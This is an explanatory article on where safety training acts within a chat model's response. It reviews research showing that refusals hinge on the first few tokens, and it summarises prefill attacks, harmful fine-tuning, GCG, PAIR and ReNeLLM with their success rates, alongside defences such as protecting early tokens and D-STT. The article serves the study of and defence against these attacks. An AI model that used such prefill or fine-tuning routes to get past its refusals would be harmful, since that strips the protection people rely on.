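# Where in a Generated Response Safety Training Takes Effect

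## What does it mean for safety training to sit somewhere in a response?

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer questions and follow instructions. Part of that training, called safety training or safety alignment, deals with requests the developer does not want the model to fulfil, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. It usually teaches the model to refuse them by writing something like "I cannot help with that".

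A refusal can run to several hundred tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. Safety training could change the model's behaviour at every token or only at a few. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) argues that it changes behaviour mainly over the first few output tokens, and calls this shallow safety alignment. Testing such a claim requires agreeing on what it means for training to act at a particular place in a response, and researchers have used "where" in at least three different senses.

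### One token at a time

Given a prompt x and whatever it has written so far, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train chat models, uses it to define autoregressive generation, in which each prediction depends on the tokens before it. A small change early in the product can have a large effect. Suppose training lowers the probability of one compliant first token from 0.8 to 0.01 but doesn't change how the model continues after that token. Every response that begins with it becomes eighty times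 less likely.

A base model has only been through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. An aligned model is a base model trained further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Lambert shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with text about governors, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on it, answers in two sentences and stops. Chat models also learn a template of formatting tokens that separate the speakers. The tokens that open the model's turn are called the assistant header, and the first position of a response comes right after it.

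### How training teaches refusal

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a person or another model writes a complete, suitable refusal to a harmful request, and training raises the probability of each token of that refusal, given the request and the refusal's earlier tokens. The loss is the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the response. Pretraining uses the same loss, but Lambert explains that SFT leaves the prompt's tokens out of it, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. Because the examples are complete refusals, the model is trained to predict the fortieth token only after thirty-nine tokens of refusing. Qi and colleagues point out that people do not naturally write examples that begin to comply and then refuse. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the updates are concentrated near the start of the refusal, even though the loss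 covers all of it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on text it has just written. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied it to GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human demonstrations. Human comparisons between model outputs are used to train a reward model, which gives each whole response a single score, r(x, y). The model being tuned then samples responses, and an optimiser makes high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. If people prefer responses that refuse harmful requests, those responses score well. However, only responses the model samples are scored. Qi and colleagues note that once a model refuses reliably, its samples hardly ever contain a harmful opening, so training can rarely penalise one.

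Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a loss on a fixed set of answer pairs can pursue the same objective. For each prompt there is a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, in the safety case a refusal and a compliant reply, and training minimises

−log σ( β log [π(c | x) / π₀(c | x)] − β log [π(r | x) / π₀(r | x)] )

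Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to π₀. Each step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. So DPO, unlike SFT on refusals, computes its loss partly on harmful text, but its training data still contain no example of a refusal that follows a harmful start. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the loss depends only on the totals. A gap between the two answers that comes entirely from the first token lowers the loss as much as an equal gap spread over three hundred tokens.

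Developers usually run several such stages in a row. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Refusal data can be a small part of the mix. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a breakdown in which CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline, supplies 10,957 of about 2.1 million SFT examples and 2,203 of about 150,000 DPO pairs.

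### Measuring the change

To say how much training changed a model at some position, researchers compare the aligned and the base model's probabilities for the next token there. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same vocabulary,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)], summed over every token v.

It is zero when the two agree and grows as P puts weight where Q puts little. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "No" and "Yes", and a harmful request. The aligned model gives "No" a probability of 0.9 and "Yes" 0.1; the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms,

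KL(aligned‖base) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15.

At a later position, where the aligned model has 0.60 and 0.40 and the base model has 0.55 and 0.45, the same sum is about 0.005, over two hundred times smaller than at the opening position. The sum also depends on the order of the arguments. With the base model first, the opening position gives 1.36 instead of 1.15.

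Plotting KL by position also requires a text on which to compare the two models, and the choice of text affects what the curve measures. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers prepared in advance, so their curve describes an aligned model partway through a reply it would seldom have started. The models can also be compared on the aligned model's own answers. The values at each position, averaged over such answers, then add up to the KL divergence between the two models' whole responses. The drift penalty in RLHF is the same kind of total, measured from the SFT model instead of the base model, and it does not specify how the divergence should be distributed across positions.

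The other main measurement is a behavioural one, the harmful-response rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Researchers call it the attack success rate when someone is deliberately trying to get harmful answers. They usually use another model to classify the answers. Qi and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 to judge the answers to 330 harmful instructions.

Automatic judges can disagree about whether an attack succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers that try to provoke harmful output. Of these, 39 used trained classifiers, 35 a prompted language model, 14 a search for refusal phrases and 13 human annotators, often in combination. The team then ran eight automatic evaluators on identical outputs. For the same 520 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate was 1.9% according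 to one classifier, 7.7% according to another and 5.0% according to hand labels by one of the researchers. The 7.7% figure came largely from refusals that the classifier flagged as successful attacks, mostly replies to requests about bombs or weapons. Searching for refusal phrases is also poorly suited to the present question, because it cannot distinguish an answer that refuses throughout from one that refuses and then complies.

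*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results, with the judges it tested doing on average only slightly better than chance against 6,642 human labels. But its labellers saw only answers that an automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Small differences between papers that use different judges probably mean little, but large ones are more reliable. For example, all eight evaluators that Wan and colleagues tested agreed on which of two attacks was far stronger, with gaps of 58 to 91 percentage points.

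Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, give an idea of what each training stage contributes. They put the harmful requests of a test set called SORRY-Bench to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at successive stages. The base model gave harmful answers to 39.0% of them, and after SFT the rate was 3.0%. DPO raised it again, and after the final reinforcement learning it stood at 3.9%. In this recipe, then, SFT accounts for nearly all of the drop. (The base model's other 61% need not be refusals. A base model that wanders off the subject gives no harmful help either.)

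### Three meanings of "where"

Most claims about where safety training sits in a response concern the positions at which training changed the token probabilities. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of these changes for chat training in general. They had aligned models answer 1,000 questions and checked how the base model ranked the token that the aligned model produced at each position. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and among the top three in 92.2%. The remaining tokens were largely words of style and caution, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", and the two models differed more at early positions than at late ones. This kind of measurement shows where the models differ, but not which differences matter for how the answer turns out.

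That requires another experiment, in which one replaces a token and sees what follows. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through an answer from GPT-3.5 token by token, substituting other likely tokens and sampling many continuations from each. In one trivia question, the model's eventual answer stayed with the right actress, Robin Tunney, until the thirty-fourth token, then switched to a wrong one. They call such places forking tokens. A follow-up, *Forking Fast* (2026), reports that answers typically stay stable for long stretches separated by sharp breaks, and warns that a break is hard to tell from noise when there are few samples.

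Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, applies the idea to harm. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished response given its first t tokens. The harm information at position t is the average of (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)², which measures how much that token typically changes the expected harm. If, in the two-token model, an answer beginning with "Yes" turns out harmful 80% of the time and one beginning with "No" never does, the first position carries harm information of about 0.10 in the base model and 0.06 in the aligned one. In a model that writes "No" 999 times out of 1,000, it carries 0.0006. But if someone uses a forced opening, placing "Yes" at the start of the answer before the model begins to write, the expected harm is the same in all three models. Harm information weights each token's effect by how likely the model is to choose that token, while the effect of a forced opening doesn't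 depend on that probability.

"Where" can also mean the point at which the network's internal state already contains the decision. At every token the network computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that it uses to calculate the probabilities for the next token. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the finished answer will be a refusal. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) did this with four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. A probe on the first thinking token had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The choice of token also matters. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when the assistant header is inserted again partway through an answer, the hidden states at the header cleanly separate harmful from harmless text, while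 those at the last written token remain mixed. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network acts on it.

The three can occur at different positions in the same response. Suppose training has taught a model to open every answer with "I", whether it continues "I cannot help" or "I can help", and suppose the base model rarely opens that way. The KL divergence between the two models is then large at the first token, but that token is the same whether the model refuses or complies. Replacing "cannot" with "can" at the second token turns the refusal into compliance. A probe might predict the refusal earlier still, from the hidden state at the assistant header, before the model has written either word. In a similar result, Ri and colleagues found that the hidden state at the first thinking token predicted the outcome well, while the word itself predicted it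 barely better than chance.

### Position in the text and order of writing

So far we have assumed that a model generates tokens in reading order, but the chain rule does not require this. We can also factor p(y | x) starting from the last token or from the middle, as long as each factor conditions on the tokens already in place. Ordinary chat generation goes from left to right, so the fifth token of the text is also the fifth token the model produces.

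A token's position in a response does not always match the order in which it was generated. In infilling, a model writes the missing middle of a text whose ending already exists. A diffusion language model starts from blanks and fills them in any order over several rounds, called denoising steps. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) treats position and denoising step as separate axes, and finds that the tokens a diffusion model fixes in the earliest steps influence safety most. Reasoning models write from left to right, but the first word of the visible answer may come after thousands of tokens of thinking. Latif and colleagues judge the thinking and the answer separately, because either can contain harmful help while the other refuses.

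The phrase "the first few tokens" can therefore mean the tokens at the start of the response or the tokens the model generates first. Experiments on ordinary chat generation alone cannot show which of the two matters, because the tokens at the start are also the ones generated first.

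## Do refusals depend on the first few tokens?

Much of the evidence for ordinary chat generation comes from one paper on shallow safety alignment, which Qi and colleagues posted in June 2024 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They mainly tested Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-IT, small open models whose safety training they considered closest to that of commercial systems. Because the weights were public, they could compare each chat model with its base model, write the start of a model's answers themselves, and retrain the models.

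### Refusal openings

On HEx-PHI, a test set of 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of harmful use, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". Openings this uniform suggest that safety training could succeed easily by making one phrase very likely and leaving the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

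To measure how much a refusal opening alone reduces harmful answers, Qi and colleagues began the two base models' responses with refusal phrases and let the models continue. The table gives the share of requests that still got a harmful answer.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
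| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the aligned versions of Llama-2 and Gemma gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests, respectively. Qi and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the opening "I cannot fulfill" was enough to make a base model as safe as an aligned one. That is nearly true of Gemma, but base Llama-2 still gave harmful answers to about one request in twenty with this opening.

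The likely reason is that people who write "I cannot" rarely go on to do what they have just declined to do. A base model learns that pattern from ordinary text during pretraining, so safety training only has to supply the opening. This shows that a shortcut exists, but not that aligned models rely on it, because a model that had learned to refuse at every point in its answer would also begin with a stock phrase. Researchers have to remove the opening to tell which of these a model has learned.

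### Harmful openings

Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to the same 330 requests from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safety training undone. They started Llama-2-7B-Chat's response with the first tokens of each answer and let the model write the rest. The harmful-response rate was zero with no forced tokens, 42.1% with five, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty.

Most of the rise comes within the first five tokens, as one would expect if the refusal depended on the opening, but the dependence is only partial. Even after five harmful tokens, more than half of the answers did not count as harmful. With longer openings the harmful rate fell again, to 48.2% at 80 tokens and 47.9% at 160, and it never reached the 68.6% that the Llama-2 base model produced without a harmful opening. Some of the effect of safety training therefore seems to persist after a harmful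 opening. It is hard to say how much, because the GPT-4 judge scored answers from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as harmful, so the remaining answers may not all be refusals.

A model can also skip its usual refusal opening by chance. In another test, Qi and colleagues drew many answers to each request at different sampling settings and kept the most harmful one. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer to 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests and 84.3% of those in another test set, MaliciousInstruct. Qi and colleagues plausibly attribute this to samples that happen to miss the refusal phrase, but keeping the most harmful of many answers would expose any small weakness, wherever in the answer it occurred. If each answer has a 2% chance of being harmful, fifty answers have a 64% chance of including at least one harmful one.

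### How much the KL curve adds

Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the aligned and base models on the same harmful answers. In both model families, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They concluded that safety training mostly changes the model's predictions for those first tokens, and that an aligned model that gets past them continues much as the base model would.

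However, the curve also falls on harmless text. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues plotted it over roughly the first twenty tokens for both harmful requests and everyday instructions, and it fell for both. Lin and colleagues had earlier found the same tendency in chat models answering general questions. Qi and colleagues themselves cite Zhang and Wu, who found that fine-tuned models learn topic and style mainly at the beginning of a text. A falling curve is therefore not specific to safety training, since training a model to chat in a certain manner also produces one.

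A better test would be whether the curve falls more steeply for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Bach and colleagues used a related measure, counting the tokens at each position to which the base model gave a higher probability than the aligned model did. Over the first three positions, they found about 45 such tokens for harmful requests and 30 for harmless ones. From about the fifteenth position on, they found 35 and 25, so the gap shrinks from about 15 tokens to 10. This is weak evidence about safety, since the tokens were mostly line breaks, brackets and other formatting. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so part of the difference may come from the change of version.

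Divergence can be highest at the first tokens even when most of the total "budget" is used later. For Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests, Bach and colleagues report a divergence of about 1.8 at the first tokens and about 0.5 near the twentieth. If it were 1.8 at each of the first five tokens and 0.5 at every later one, the first five tokens of a 100-token answer would contribute 9.0 to the total and the other 95 would contribute 47.5. Whether most of the budget is used early therefore depends on how low the divergence falls and how long the answer is.

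The curve is also limited because it is measured on harmful answers. These are the right text for predicting what happens after a forced opening, but they are much less informative about everyday use, where the model nearly always refuses harmful requests.

Safety training can teach the model something at a position even if the divergence there is small. For example, at every token of a harmful answer, the aligned model might have a 1% chance of breaking off to refuse and the base model a 0.01% chance. If the two models otherwise agree, the KL divergence at each position is only about 0.04, so the curve would look almost flat. Yet over 100 tokens, the aligned model would break off 63% of the time and the base model 1% of the time.

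A large KL divergence shows that two models differ but not which is safer, so Qi and colleagues call it a "neutral measure". Experiments that force the opening of a response give better evidence, because they measure what the model writes next. Experiments that change or protect the early tokens and then count harmful answers give even better evidence.

### Retraining and protecting the first five tokens

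Developers often let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Earlier studies had found that a small number of harmful examples can undo the model's safety training. Qi and colleagues tracked this process token by token as they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

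At the beginning of this training, the loss was high on the first few tokens of the harmful answers and much lower on the rest. This means the aligned model was unlikely to start such an answer, but more likely to continue one that had already been started. The gradient, which determines how the weights change, was also largest for the early tokens. After a few updates, the retrained model differed from the original mostly at the start of its answers.

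Harmless data can have a similar but milder effect. Ten updates on database queries raised the harmful-response rate from 1.5% to 13.6%, and ten on dialogue summaries raised it to 22.1%. The gradients were again largest at the first tokens. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to begin helpful answers with a friendly phrase. The new examples begin directly with the query or summary, so training strongly counters that tendency. They hypothesize that this may also disrupt the refusal phrases the model uses in the same position.

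If damage to the opening is what makes the model unsafe, then protecting the opening should keep it safe. To test this, they replaced the usual fine-tuning loss with

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" proposes a fine-tuning loss that limits how far a model moves from its original safety-trained version at each token. For a prompt x and response y, the loss is −Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log [π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)] ), where π is the model being fine-tuned, π₀ is the original model, σ is the sigmoid function, and a larger βₜ constrains position t more tightly. When the constraint was strongest on the first five tokens, fine-tuning attacks produced fewer harmful responses than they did under standard fine-tuning, which suggests that refusals depend heavily on those tokens.

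The symbols mean the same as in the DPO loss, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the aligned model. Unlike DPO, this loss needs no rejected answers and treats each token separately. The constant βₜ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to π₀ at position t.

The gradient shows how the hold works. At each position it equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight,

w = 2 / (1 + R^β),

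where R is the token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the frozen copy. When training starts, R is 1 at every position, so w is also 1 and the model learns as usual. As a token from the training data becomes more likely than it was before, R grows and w shrinks, and it shrinks faster when β is large.

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all the others. If a token has become 100 times more likely than it was in the aligned model, the weight on its gradient is 0.18 at the first position, 0.0002 at the third, and 0.77 at the fiftieth. Training has therefore practically stopped pushing the token up at the third position, while at the fiftieth the weight is not far from the 1 of ordinary fine-tuning.

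After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples with this loss, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests, compared with 88.9% after fine-tuning with the ordinary loss. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The loss does little to stop the model from learning the later parts of the harmful answers, yet the model still usually refused harmful requests asked in the ordinary way. This is strong evidence that, in normal use, the first few tokens determine whether the model refuses.

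Further runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat help show which part of the method matters. The method includes a warm-up that gradually increases the size of the updates over the first ten steps. Without it, the early updates can do damage before the weights w shrink. The table also covers fine-tuning on two harmless tasks, summarising dialogues (Samsum) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

| Fine-tuning loss | Harmful answers after harmful examples | Harmful answers after Samsum | Accuracy on GSM8K after training on it |
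|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 23.4% | 41.7% |
| Ordinary, with warm-up | 89.4% | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| First five tokens held, no warm-up | 29.1% | 23.1% | 37.2% |
| First five tokens held, with warm-up | 4.6% | 3.2% | 37.4% |
| β = 0.1 at every token | 86.2% | 3.9% | 39.4% |
| β = 0.5 at every token | 7.2% | 3.5% | 34.8% |
| β = 2 at every token | 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

The hold on the early tokens clearly matters against harmful examples. Warm-up alone does nothing, the hold alone brings the rate down to 29.1%, and the two together bring it down to 4.6%. With Samsum, warm-up alone lowers the rate from 23.4% to 3.8% and the hold alone barely changes it, so this case gives little evidence about the first five tokens.

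Holding every token firmly gives the lowest harmful-response rate, but the model hardly learns the new task, and its accuracy on GSM8K falls from 25.5% before fine-tuning to 2.1%. Holding only the first five tokens is nearly as safe and keeps most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Protecting the first five tokens is therefore enough, at least against this attack. Whether it is necessary is less clear, since none of these runs held the later tokens firmly and left the first five free.

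### Guarding the first token while the model writes

A developer can also protect the opening of a response during generation, without retraining the original model. SafeDecoding (Xu et al., 2024) uses a second copy of the model, called the expert, that has been fine-tuned on refusals. For the first two tokens, it shifts the original model's probabilities towards the expert's, which makes refusal wording more likely. After that, the original model generates normally.

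Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, reduced the intervention to a single token. Their method, D-STT, needs no fine-tuning. It collects refusals from the model it is meant to protect, uses GPT-4 to check that they are refusals, and records how often each token comes first. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first token was "I" in 87.5% of cases, "As" in 8.3% and "It" in 4.2%. At inference, D-STT draws the first token of every answer at random from this list, in the same proportions, without judging whether the request is harmful. The model then writes the rest as usual.

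Gu and colleagues tested eight attacks, each of which alters the prompt to make the model more likely to comply. One of them, GCG, searches for added text that makes an agreeable opening likely. Against Vicuna-7B, a chat model with fairly weak safety training, GCG succeeded 98% of the time without a defence and never with D-STT. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 88% of the time without a defence and 6% with D-STT. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. Two people also read a sample of 50 answers per model that this test had classed as harmless, and found no harmful text after a refusal.

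With D-STT, harmless answers usually start with "I" too, so that word alone is not a refusal. The refusal appears only in the next token or two, when the model continues with "cannot" or "apologize". D-STT therefore seems to rely on safety training having changed the model's behaviour at several early positions, and one token is enough to bring that behaviour back.

Protecting the opening of a response works less well against attacks that disguise a harmful request as some other task. One such attack, ReNeLLM, still succeeded 46% of the time against Vicuna-7B, 40% against Gemma-2-9B and 38% against Qwen2.5-7B. A model that doesn't recognise a request as harmful can begin with "I" and then help. The weakness is then probably in how the model reads the request, which protecting the opening can't fully fix.

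SafeDecoding did worse than D-STT in Gu and colleagues' comparison. It stopped GCG almost as well on Vicuna-7B, with 4% of attacks succeeding, but ReNeLLM still succeeded 98% of the time. On Gemma-2-9B it often ended the answer before the model had written anything useful. It also lowered the quality of Llama-2's harmless answers, which GPT-4 scored at 4.11 out of 5 without a defence, 4.05 with D-STT and 3.56 with SafeDecoding.

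D-STT also has drawbacks. With it, Gemma-2-9B refused 20.8% of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding requests, up from 12.0%, although the other three models changed by two percentage points or less. On HumanEval, a programming test, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.0% to 63.4% and Gemma-2-9B from 58.5% to 51.8%, even after a program had removed the extra text around the code. Gu and colleagues describe the losses on programming and mathematics as "extremely marginal", which fits their mathematics results but not these drops on HumanEval.

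### Newer models

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and training methods have changed since, but refusals still begin in much the same way. Gu and colleagues also collected refusals from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, and all the refusals began with "I". These refusals don't show what the models would do if someone else wrote the opening of the response.

*Any-Depth Alignment* provides more direct evidence, with longer forced openings and more recent models. The researchers took harmful answers averaging over 3,500 tokens from a deliberately misaligned GPT model. They made each tested model continue from openings of various lengths taken from these answers, then searched its next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% with no forced opening to below 10% with a 25-token one, including for gpt-oss-120b,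 an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

Claude Sonnet 4, also from 2025, refused fewer than 25% of the AdvBench requests after a 100-token opening. Its refusal rates on four test sets fell to between about 0% and 15% as the openings approached 2,500 tokens. Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests on the same four sets after a 500-token opening.

These figures count refusals, while those of Qi and colleagues count harmful answers. A refusal rate below 10% doesn't mean that over 90% of the answers were harmful, because a model might write something vague or harmless after the forced opening, refuse in words that the search doesn't recognise, or refuse only after the 50 tokens have passed. Even so, refusals fell steeply in models from several developers, so the result for Llama-2 is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one early model. Training a model to recover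 from a harmful start doesn't remove the problem entirely. A version of Gemma-2-9B with such training still refused only 47% to 61% of requests after 500 tokens.

There seem to be no published curves of this kind for the leading models of 2026, and outsiders would now find it hard to produce one for some of them. In 2024 Qi and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic's interface let callers write the start of Claude's answer. Anthropic's guide, *Prefill Claude's response*, recommended this for skipping preambles and enforcing output formats, although it did not work when extended thinking was switched on.

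According to Anthropic's current interface documentation, which still describes the feature, some models don't support it and return an error. Agno's *Fix assistant message prefill compatibility for Claude 4.6 across all providers* (2026), a release note for software that connects to Claude, identifies these as Claude 4.6 and later models. The restriction stops callers from forcing an opening through the interface, but it doesn't show how the newer models would respond to one. Anyone running an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b can still write the start of its answer.

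## Why does training change the early tokens most?

Training changes the early tokens most partly because few training texts begin harmfully and then refuse. Qi and colleagues pointed out this shortage for both SFT and RLHF. It can be severe in RLHF. If a model begins to comply with one in a thousand harmful requests, only about ten of 10,000 responses sampled for such requests could teach it to stop partway.

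This explains why models don't learn to recover from a harmful start, but it doesn't fully explain why training changes the early tokens most. SFT trains on every token of a refusal, including many late ones, and DPO also trains on complete harmful replies. A model that hasn't yet learned to refuse produces many harmful openings, which RLHF could in principle use to teach it to recover. In 2026, Young and, separately, Lyu, Jia and colleagues, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, looked for a further cause by working out how much of the gradient comes from each token position.

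### Expected harm and the harm horizon

Young assumes that every complete response y has a harm score between 0 and 1, and that training minimises

λ E[Harm(y)] + KL(P‖P_base).

Here P is the model in training, E is the average over responses it generates, and λ is the weight on avoiding harm. RLHF has roughly this form, with low reward in place of high harm.

As before, hₜ is the expected harm of the finished response given its first t tokens. If, before the model picks token t, we average hₜ over all the tokens it might pick, weighted by their probabilities, we get hₜ₋₁. A single token can raise or lower the expected harm, but the possible changes average to zero. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

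Write Δₜ for the jump hₜ − hₜ₋₁. The harm of the finished response is the starting value plus all the jumps:

Harm(y) = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ.

Each jump averages zero whatever came before it, so jumps at different positions are uncorrelated, and the variance of the harm is the sum of the average squared jumps. The average squared jump at position t is the harm information Iₜ, so Iₜ is that position's share of the total variance.

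For each token, let sₜ be the gradient of log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) with respect to the model's weights, which is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The average of sₜ over the tokens the model might pick is zero, because making some tokens more likely makes others less likely. The gradient of the expected harm is the average of Harm(y) × (s₁ + … + sₙ), by a standard identity in reinforcement learning.

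Young replaces Harm(y) in this product with h₀ and the jumps. Nearly all the terms then vanish. A jump before position t is already fixed when the model picks token t, so multiplying it by sₜ still gives an average of zero. A jump after position t averages zero once token t is in place. Only the jump at position t itself remains:

∇E[Harm] = Σ E[ Cov(hₜ, sₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ], summed over every position t.

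A position thus contributes to the gradient only if the choice of token there changes the expected harm, because the covariance is zero when every token the model could write at position t leads to the same hₜ. Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest k such that Iₜ is zero at every position after k. The first k tokens then determine the harm completely, and later tokens contribute nothing to the gradient.

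Suppose a model answers a harmful request with "Sure" 30% of the time and "Sorry" 70% of the time, and that "Sure" always leads to harm while "Sorry" never does. The expected harm starts at 0.3 and jumps to 1 or 0 with the first token, so

I₁ = 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

Later tokens don't change the outcome, so I₂ is 0. Now suppose the model switches to a refusal half the time after "Sure", and the second token determines whether it does. The expected harm starts at 0.15 and moves to 0.5 after "Sure" or 0 after "Sorry". In the 30% of responses that begin with "Sure", the second token then moves it to 1 or 0.

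| | "Sure" always leads to harm | The model turns back half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm at the start | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| I₁ | 0.21 | 0.0525 |
| I₂ | 0 | 0.075 |
| Gradient for the first choice | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| Gradient for the second choice | 0 | 0.075 |

The last two rows show how fast expected harm changes with the log-odds of writing "Sure" and with the log-odds of continuing to a harmful response afterwards. Once the model sometimes stops short of a harmful response after writing "Sure", training pushes it to do so more often.

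How much the model learns to turn back after "Sure" depends heavily on how often it did so at the start. Suppose we reduce expected harm in small gradient steps, with separate parameters for the two choices, until the probability of "Sure" falls from 30% to 0.1%. A model that initially turned back half the time then does so 99.6% of the time, while one that started at 1% reaches only about 1.1%. In the second case, harmful openings disappear from the samples before the model has learned what to do after them, which is the shortage that Qi and colleagues described.

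### Predictable refusals

Lyu and colleagues start from the observation that a base model forced to begin with a refusal phrase usually continues with a refusal. The later tokens of refusals in the training data are therefore easy for it to predict, and training on tokens that a model already predicts well changes its weights very little.

They call this property autoregressive consistency. Formally, for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives each next token of the training text a probability above 1 − ε. They assume this holds for both refusals and harmful replies. For ε = 0.01, the model would have to give every token after t_c a probability above 99%.

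A model turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities, and when one token is almost certain, changing the logits slightly has little effect on the probabilities. Let A be the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits. The sum of its squared entries is at most 1 − Σp(v)², which is at most 1 − (1 − ε)² and so below 2ε. The size of A is then below √(2ε). If C limits how strongly the logits respond to the weights, the probabilities respond to them at a rate below C√(2ε), and each late refusal token contributes less than

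C√(2ε) / (1 − ε)

to the SFT gradient. The DPO gradient is a weighted difference between terms of this kind for the refusal and for the harmful reply, so the same limit applies to its late terms. Lyu and colleagues then show by induction that the late predictions remain nearly certain after each update. The trained model ends up close to the base model at late positions, and this includes late positions in harmful text.

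However, the measured probabilities are well below what the assumption requires. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful reply, and computed the probability that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models gave to each next token. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They describe this as support for a "soft" version of the assumption, since the probability in open-ended text is split among many possible wordings.

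The theorem's limit is too loose to be useful for a token with probability 0.5, because it is 2C and no token can contribute more than about 1.41C. The gradient with respect to the logits can be calculated directly, and for a token with probability p its size is between 1 − p and 1.41 × (1 − p). That is at least 0.95 for a surprising first token with p = 0.05, and at least 0.5 for a late token with p = 0.5. The late token's gradient is still smaller, but only by a factor of about two, and a refusal has far more late tokens than early ones.

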